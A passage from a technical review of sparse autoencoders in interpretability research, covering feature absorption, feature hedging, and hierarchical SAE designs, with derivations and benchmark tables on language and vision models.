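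If the parent's activation is $m - \delta c$, and $m$ and $c$ are independent and have equal variance, the derivation predicts a negative correlation between the parent's and child's activations of $-\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, or about −0.45 at $\delta = 0.5$. If the two features tend to be strong together, the correlation can stay positive despite the absorption, so counting only groups with a negative correlation may underestimate how common absorption is.

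Absorption isn't the only possible cause of a negative correlation between the strengths of parent and child. Grandien and colleagues normalise the image embeddings before training. If this gives every embedding the same length, a stronger child leaves less of that length for the parent, so their strengths could be negatively correlated even with $\delta = 0$. Low activation dominance is even harder to interpret. In the derivation, any $\delta$ above zero makes the parent weaker than the child. But a child can also be stronger for reasons other than absorption. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of an egg, which a model may recognise with more certainty than it recognises that the egg came from a chicken.

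Soft absorption becomes a problem for the graph when something raises the minimum activation a latent needs to count as firing. In a TopK SAE, for example, a weakened parent may drop out of the top k activations on a crowded image.

### Tied and untied encoders

Absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder to differ. The parent's decoder is still $f_1$, but its encoder also contains $-\delta f_2$. The child's encoder contains only $f_2$, but its decoder also contains $f_1$. A tied SAE uses the same vector for encoder and decoder, so it cannot represent this solution.

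*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* found that tying the weights eliminated absorption, both with four perpendicular features and with ten features represented in nine dimensions, although reconstruction was no longer perfect in the second case. Early SAEs were tied, but Bricken and colleagues untied theirs, and most later work has done the same. A commenter on the post warns that tied SAEs are much less sparse on real data.

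The fix also depends on having enough latents. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed something like absorption. It reproduces the problem with 20 features and only five latents. The SAE had latents for a parent feature's two children but none for the parent. Each child's latent took on part of the parent's direction and a negative component of the other child's direction.

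The child latents in this experiment also fired weakly when the parent occurred alone, which would affect a graph differently from ordinary absorption. With a floor of zero, two siblings could overlap on many of the parent's inputs, and this might produce an edge between them even though neither is more general.

### Feature hedging

A dictionary with too few latents mixes features even when its weights are untied. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and attributes it to the reconstruction loss, not the sparsity penalty. Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features, whereas hedging occurs when only one has a latent, which picks up part of the other feature because the two are correlated.

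In the simplest example, an SAE has only one latent for two features, a parent and its child. The parent occurs on 25% of inputs, and the child occurs on 20% of those inputs. Ideally the latent would represent only the parent, but its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder.

A short calculation explains the quarter. Let the latent's direction be $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. The reconstruction error is lowest when the average squared projection of the inputs onto this direction is highest:

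$$p_{10}\cos^2\theta + p_{11}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$. Here $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, so $\theta$ is about 13° and the ratio of the two cosines, $\tan\theta$, is 0.24. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because including some of the child doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs.

Hedging and absorption have opposite effects on the parent's encoder. In this example, the parent latent's activation is 1.20 when the child feature is present and 0.97 when it isn't, so hedging makes the parent fire more strongly on the child's inputs. Hedging shouldn't remove a true parent–child edge, but the child feature has no latent of its own, so the graph contains neither the child nor an edge to it.

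The greater danger is false edges, at least when features are correlated without one implying the other. Suppose a small dictionary has a "field" latent but no "cow" latent. The "field" latent may include some of the cow direction and fire weakly on a cow in a barn. It could then cover a latent for ear tags, which have nothing to do with fields. In the toy experiments, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this mixing by discouraging the extra firings. When features are negatively correlated, the latent takes on a *negative* part of the other feature, and no penalty prevents it.

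To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoders should lose some of the directions that the new latents represent. This happened at every width they tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. In one case, a new latent represented style sheets in web pages, and the old latent whose decoder lost the most of that direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

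Choosing a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption therefore leads to more hedging. Real SAEs probably have both problems, since even very large ones seem to miss some features. For this reason, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) recommends testing SAEs on artificial data with more features than the SAE has latents. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off internally, because their smallest nested dictionaries must reconstruct the input with very few latents.

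### When latents match no feature

Explanations of both absorption and hedging assume that latents roughly correspond to features. Plascencia (2026) tested this assumption in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using data with a known hierarchy. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In some pairs, depending on the setting, one feature occurred only when the other did.

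For two nested features, existing theory shows that the best possible dictionary has one direction for the parent and one for the parent and child combined, as in full absorption. Plascencia ran 200 fits across ten settings and found no latent that merged two features this way and no SAE that recovered the full set of features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the typical feature's best match had a cosine of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Another 3,300 fits with a more standard training method also produced no merges or full recoveries. Changing the share of nested pairs made little difference, though it also changed how often the children occurred.

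Even without absorption, a coverage graph would be uninformative in this state because the average latent fired on 23% to 48% of inputs. At that rate, unrelated latents would overlap heavily by chance, and an edge wouldn't connect two identifiable concepts.

The result shows that nested features don't always lead to absorption, but it is weak evidence about how common absorption is in the SAEs people use. Plascencia used a plain L1 SAE, without the techniques modern SAEs use to control sparsity, on data with about eight features active at once in only 64 dimensions. The latents in Grandien and colleagues' CLIP SAEs fire on about 1% of images on average. In the spelling experiments, one or two latents stood out clearly for most letters, and the absorbed parents are recognisable latents that fail to fire in specific cases.

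## Whether missing parents can be recovered without retraining

Absorption moves the parent's direction into the child's decoder instead of destroying it. So even when the parent–child relation doesn't show in how the two latents fire together, it might still be recoverable from their other properties without retraining. The alternative is to train a dictionary in which parents keep firing when their children do.

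### Similar directions, separate firings

In the derivation of absorption, the parent's decoder is $f_1$ and the child's is $f_2 + \delta f_1$, so the cosine between them is $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. At full absorption ($\delta = 1$), the two latents never fire together and the cosine reaches 0.71. The pairs with perfect coverage that Cao and colleagues found in a flat SAE had an average decoder cosine of 0.060. Searching for latents that have similar decoders but fire separately should therefore find edges that a coverage rule misses.

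Siblings look much like a parent and the child that absorbs it. If "dog" and "cat" both fully absorb "animal", their decoders share the animal direction and have a cosine of 0.5, and the two latents also rarely fire together. Encoders could in principle distinguish the two cases. In the derivation, the parent's encoder has a cosine of −0.71 with the child's, while the encoders of two siblings are perpendicular. But an SAE can absorb in more than one way. If the child's encoder is $f_1 + f_2$ with a bias of −1, the outputs are the same, but the parent's and child's encoders are also perpendicular.

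The cosine between decoders can also be much lower than 0.71. The "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied had a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, and the main "S" latent had about 0.6. If the two latents share only the probe's direction, the cosine between them is about 0.07. Among 16,000 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, about four would have a cosine at least that high with the "S" latent by chance.

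A latent's effect on later computation depends on how strongly it fires, so comparing effects may reveal relations that decoder cosines miss. Researchers on LessWrong tested this with two Gemma-2-2B SAEs by switching off latents in one and recording how latents in the later one changed. If the later SAE has separate latents for "short" and "starts with S", switching off the earlier, absorbing "short" latent should change both, while switching off the earlier "starts with S" latent should change only its later counterpart. This difference would also give the edge between the two earlier latents a direction. The researchers then looked for pairs that never fired together but had similar effects, measured by the cosine between their lists of changes.

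The method did not work in practice. The scores did not separate into two clusters, so there was no natural cutoff, and the researchers could find pairs that looked like absorption at both ends of the range. Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated. Others fired together on prompts the researchers made up, although they had not done so on about a million other prompts. Latents for single tokens were also a problem. For example, a "Barack" latent and an "Obama" latent would never fire on the same token but would have similar effects.

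More data might remove the coincidences, but it would not help with "Barack" and "Obama", which really do have similar effects and fire separately. The theory also requires the later SAE not to have the same absorption. If it also has a "short" latent that has absorbed "S", the two earlier latents affect different later latents, and the shared effect disappears.

### Returning the parent's share

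Once the parent is known, the repair itself is simple algebra. Shen and colleagues split a child's decoder into a part along its parents' decoders and a remainder $r_c$. With one parent, $d_c = \delta d_p + r_c$, and the two latents' joint contribution to the reconstruction can be rewritten as

$$f_c(x)\,d_c + f_p(x)\,d_p = f_c(x)\,r_c + \left(f_p(x) + \delta f_c(x)\right) d_p.$$

The total is unchanged, but the parent's activation now includes the share that the child had absorbed. "Animal" becomes active again on dog tokens.

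This correction cannot be used to find the parent, however, because the corrected parent is active whenever the child is, for any $\delta$ above zero. Coverage would be 1 for every pair whose decoders have a positive cosine, which is about half of all pairs of random directions.

Shen and colleagues use coverage and their other tests to choose the parents before the correction. In one experiment, they took a fully trained SAE, inferred its parent sets once, and applied a single training update based on this split. On the first-letter benchmark, the absorption fraction fell from 42.08% to 28.11% and full absorption from 38.92% to 27.56%, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity.

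This is good evidence that a trained SAE retains much of the parent's information, since a brief adjustment recovers a third of what was lost to absorption. But the update changes the SAE's weights, so it is light retraining. Candidate parents must first pass a coverage test, and a parent that never fires on a child's tokens would not become a candidate for that child. The method is therefore better suited to weakened parents than to missing ones.

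### Parents from a smaller dictionary

Another approach is to look for the parent in a smaller SAE trained on the same activations. The smaller SAE may have an "animal" latent but no "dog" latent to absorb it, while the larger SAE has the "dog" latent. Each SAE's sparsity penalty applies only to its own latents, so training doesn't discourage the small SAE's "animal" latent from firing when the large SAE's "dog" latent does. In the running example, the large SAE's own "animal" latent covers "dog" at only 0.19 after absorption, while the small SAE's could still cover it at 0.95.

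*Tree Methodology* builds its trees this way, with a loose MCS cutoff of 0.6. Some latents end up with several parents, but the viewer keeps only the highest-scoring one. *Tree Methodology* acknowledges that this obscures the true structure.

Absorption rates support the idea. Luo and colleagues trained four SAEs independently on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 50 active latents per token, and also trained the same four sizes together in their hierarchical SAE (HSAE):

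| Dictionary size | Absorption, separate SAEs | Absorption, HSAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 4,096 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| 8,192 | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| 16,384 | 15.6% | 7.8% |

The smallest separate SAE has less than a tenth of the absorption of the largest, so its general latents should make more reliable parents.

The method assumes that the small dictionary learned the general feature. Training a small SAE favours the features that reduce reconstruction error most, which tend to be common and strong rather than general. The small SAE might therefore have no "marsupial" latent even though the larger SAE has one for kangaroos. Hedging is also worse in small dictionaries and can produce false children.

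An edge between two SAEs also leaves the larger dictionary's own hierarchy incomplete. One could match the small SAE's "animal" latent to the large SAE's latent with the most similar decoder, then attach the children to that latent. This matching needs no labels, but it fails if the larger dictionary has several specific latents in place of the general one, as happened with base64.

### Training parents and children together

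HSAE turns the cross-dictionary approach into a training method. Its four levels are separate dictionaries, and each latent's parent is the latent in the next smaller dictionary with the most similar encoder. Luo and colleagues update these assignments every 5,000 steps. An extra loss term penalises the difference between a parent's contribution and the sum of its children's:

$$\Big\lVert f_p(x)\,d_p - \sum_{c} f_c(x)\,d_c \Big\rVert^2.$$

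Training also randomly replaces some parents' contributions with those of their children, at a rate of 5%. Removing the loss term raised the average mismatch between when parents fire and when any of their children do from 21.3 to 29.7, while removing the random replacement raised it by only 0.9.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues linked the separately trained SAEs afterwards with the same encoder rule. The average coverage was:

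| Model and layer | HSAE | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 |

Joint training helps in every case, but less than one might expect from a loss designed to tie parents to children. An average HSAE edge would not meet Grandien and colleagues' 0.9 cutoff, and in Qwen3-4B the children usually fire without their parents. Luo and colleagues do not determine whether the remaining exceptions come from the method or from activations that are not hierarchical.

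The baseline is also weaker than it could be because it picks each parent by encoder similarity and only then measures coverage. Picking the parent with the highest coverage would by definition score at least as well, although it might choose dense latents with no related meaning. The table therefore shows only that joint training beats one way of linking SAEs afterwards, which may not be the best way. The lower absorption in HSAE's larger dictionaries is a more convincing benefit because it does not depend on how parents are chosen.

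Tree SAEs instead keep parents and children in one dictionary, with a gate that stops a child from firing unless its parent does. The dictionary has several layers, and the reconstruction must be accurate from the first layer alone, from the first two together, and so on. This pushes parents to represent as much of each input as they can without their children.

Cao and colleagues argue that this loss makes pairs satisfy the reconstruction condition, which requires both decoders to point towards the child's concept. In their simplified model, it is approximately

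$$2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2 + 2kS_pS_c,$$

where $S_p$ and $S_c$ are the parent's and child's cosines with the concept and $k$ is the cosine between their decoders. The loss does rule out a parent that contributes nothing. But if $k$ is zero, it is lowest at $S_p = 1$ and $S_c = 0$, where the parent represents the child's whole concept and the child is useless. The reconstruction score there is zero. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this outcome as a possibility. A parent with many different children can't match all of their concepts at once, which may be what prevents it in practice.

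Shen and colleagues' graph SAE (September 2026) lets a latent have several parents. The method alternates between inferring a graph from the current dictionary and training the dictionary to fit that graph better. Each round also returns absorbed content to the parents and adds latents where the reconstruction keeps failing. The number of latents with at least one parent rose from 3,125 in the first graph to 7,091 after five rounds. Nearly 65% of the final dictionary's 30,720 latents have no edges, so the method doesn't force every latent into the hierarchy.

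### Comparing built-in and inferred edges

Shen and colleagues compared these designs on Gemma-2-2B. They tested whether each relation predicts activations on new data, whether the child adds something its parents lack, and whether a language model rates the relation as meaningful when it isn't told which method produced it.

| SAE | Source of edges | Absorption | Single-parent edges judged meaningful | Relations passing all three tests |
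|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Inferred afterwards | 51.39% | 69.13% | 40.63% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | Inferred afterwards | 12.71% | 30.38% | 25.44% |
| HSAE | Built in | 10.24% | 56.88% | 51.13% |
| Tree SAE | Built in | 5.11% | 23.25% | 18.75% |
| Graph SAE | Inferred and trained in turn | 9.16% | 76.88% | 69.56% |

The graph SAE does best. Its training rewards the kinds of relation that two of the tests measure, so the language model's judgments of meaning are a fairer comparison. On meaning, it leads the flat SAE by only about 8 percentage points for single-parent edges and 17 for multi-parent ones, compared with 29 in the last column.

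The flat SAE's edges are judged meaningful more often than HSAE's or the Tree SAE's, even though it has by far the most absorption. Its overall score is lower than HSAE's, partly because of multi-parent relations, which HSAE doesn't have. Absorption evidently removes edges without making the surviving ones worse. A method that infers edges can also leave doubtful latents unconnected, whereas HSAE gives a parent to 80% of candidate children. None of these columns measures how many true edges each method misses, which is where absorption should hurt the flat SAE most.

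A separate experiment suggests that training with a graph also improves the latents. Shen and colleagues took the leading latent for each first letter and measured how much it changed the model's spelling answers. Switching it off had a 21% larger effect in the graph SAE than in the flat one, and adding it had a 14% larger effect. This is evidence that the general latent had regained some of the content it had lost, though the experiment doesn't test the graph's edges.

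### When parents and children fire together but mean little

H-SAE, which comes from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, is a different design from HSAE. The version that Grandien and colleagues trained on images has 361 general latents with 16 children each. On each image, 32 general latents fire and each activates one of its children, so a child fires only with its parent.

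The resulting hierarchy nevertheless has little meaning. Almost none of its edges pass the abstractness test, because the images that activate a child are usually more varied than those that activate its parent. The test seems sound, since 94% of the edges in ImageNet's human-made class hierarchy pass it. In one example, the parent responds to kitchens and living rooms, but its children have no clear connection to either, and one shows no coherent concept. Grandien and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to poor child latents, not to the hierarchical structure.

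The case also shows that firing rates are weak evidence of a parent–child relation. In this H-SAE, a general latent fires on about 9% of images on average, and a child on about 0.6%. Judged by coverage and firing rates alone, these pairs would look like excellent parent–child edges.

Training can also encourage a hierarchy without fixing any edges. Grandien and colleagues inferred graphs from several such SAEs with the same conditional-firing pipeline:

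| SAE | CLIP: latents in graph (level 3 or deeper) | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK | 2,120 (80) | 833 (102) | 854 (28) |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 (2) | 428 (0) | 639 (14) |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 (1,147) | 1,976 (315) | 2,905 (588) |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 245 (0) |

The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels gives the largest and deepest graph for every vision model. Its parents also fire with at least one child more often than the flat SAE's parents do. But on CLIP, specificity changes clearly only between the first and second levels, and the levels below are about equally specific. This and the many near-duplicates at those levels suggest that the graph's useful depth is less than its number of levels.

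Matching-pursuit SAEs show the opposite extreme, probably because they pick latents one at a time. After the SAE picks an "animal" parent and subtracts its contribution, less remains for a "dog" latent that points partly the same way, so the two fire together less. On Gemma-4, two of three training runs gave a single parent with its children, and the third gave nothing.

Yet the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructs CLIP embeddings best, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained compared with 11% for the flat SAE. The embeddings are the same in every case, so an empty graph shows only that this SAE does not express a hierarchy through co-firing, and the vision model may still represent one.

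### Why an enforced edge is not a discovery

A discovered edge is informative because the data could have contradicted it. In the running example, "dog" fires on 2,000 tokens and "animal" is inactive on 100 of them. If a Tree SAE made "animal" the parent of "dog", its gate would set "dog" to zero on those 100 tokens, raising coverage from 0.95 to 1 without changing the underlying network. Coverage would also be 1 for an unrelated parent, because the gate sets the child to zero wherever the parent is inactive.

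One could instead use the child's activation before the gate to count how often it would have fired without its parent. This check would be more informative, but it could overstate the exceptions, because training does little to stop a child's encoder from activating where the gate already blocks it.

HSAE's edges have no gate, so its coverage can fall well below 1, as it does in Qwen3-4B. Its coverage is therefore a real measurement, although training pushes it upwards. It measures how well the SAE can be made to fit a hierarchy, not whether an SAE trained without a hierarchy would show the same relations.

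The main evaluation of Tree SAEs is biased in the same way as the MCS comparison, because it scores pairs by coverage and the reconstruction condition, which Tree SAEs were designed to meet. A high score shows that training achieved its aim, but not that this aim captures hierarchy better than other definitions do. Tree SAE edges came last on Shen and colleagues' tests, which Tree SAEs were not designed for.

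Cao and colleagues also applied MCS to the same Tree SAEs, ignoring the built-in tree. The tree was only slightly better than MCS at identifying pairs that met their definition. Once training has produced latents that fire together, inferring the edges afterwards works almost as well as reading them from the architecture. The benefit of building in a hierarchy may therefore come mostly from the latents it produces, not the list of edges.

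### What a flat dictionary still contains

Repair depends first on whether the flat dictionary still contains the parent's information. For first letters, it contains much of it, as the "short" latent's effect on spelling shows. A feature that has split completely is harder to recover. The specific base64 latents may share a common direction, but there is no general latent to attach them to, so a repair would have to create one.

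Reading this information without labels is harder. In the derivation, reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, so we can't use reconstruction quality to tell how much of the parent a child has absorbed. A decoder equal to $f_1 + f_2$ might belong to a "dog" latent that has absorbed "animal", or to a latent for one feature whose direction happens to overlap with $f_1$. Chanin and colleagues could tell the difference because they could check that "short" starts with "S". For a more abstract feature, such as deception, it is much harder to list the inputs on which the parent should fire.

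Sparse autoencoders with built-in hierarchies are also trained without labels. Their training resolves the ambiguity by favoring some solutions over others, which helps only if the favored hierarchy resembles the network's own.

In a toy model by Shen and colleagues, a flat SAE recovered all 24 features but was credited only with the eight that have no parents, because it has no graph. Inferring a graph from that SAE would have directly tested whether the missing edges could be recovered. Researchers could run a similar test on a real model with first-letter features, by searching for absorbed parents without the letter labels and then using the labels to count how many true edges the search found. The attempt to match latents by their effects was judged only by trying prompts, so it did not measure how many true edges were recovered.
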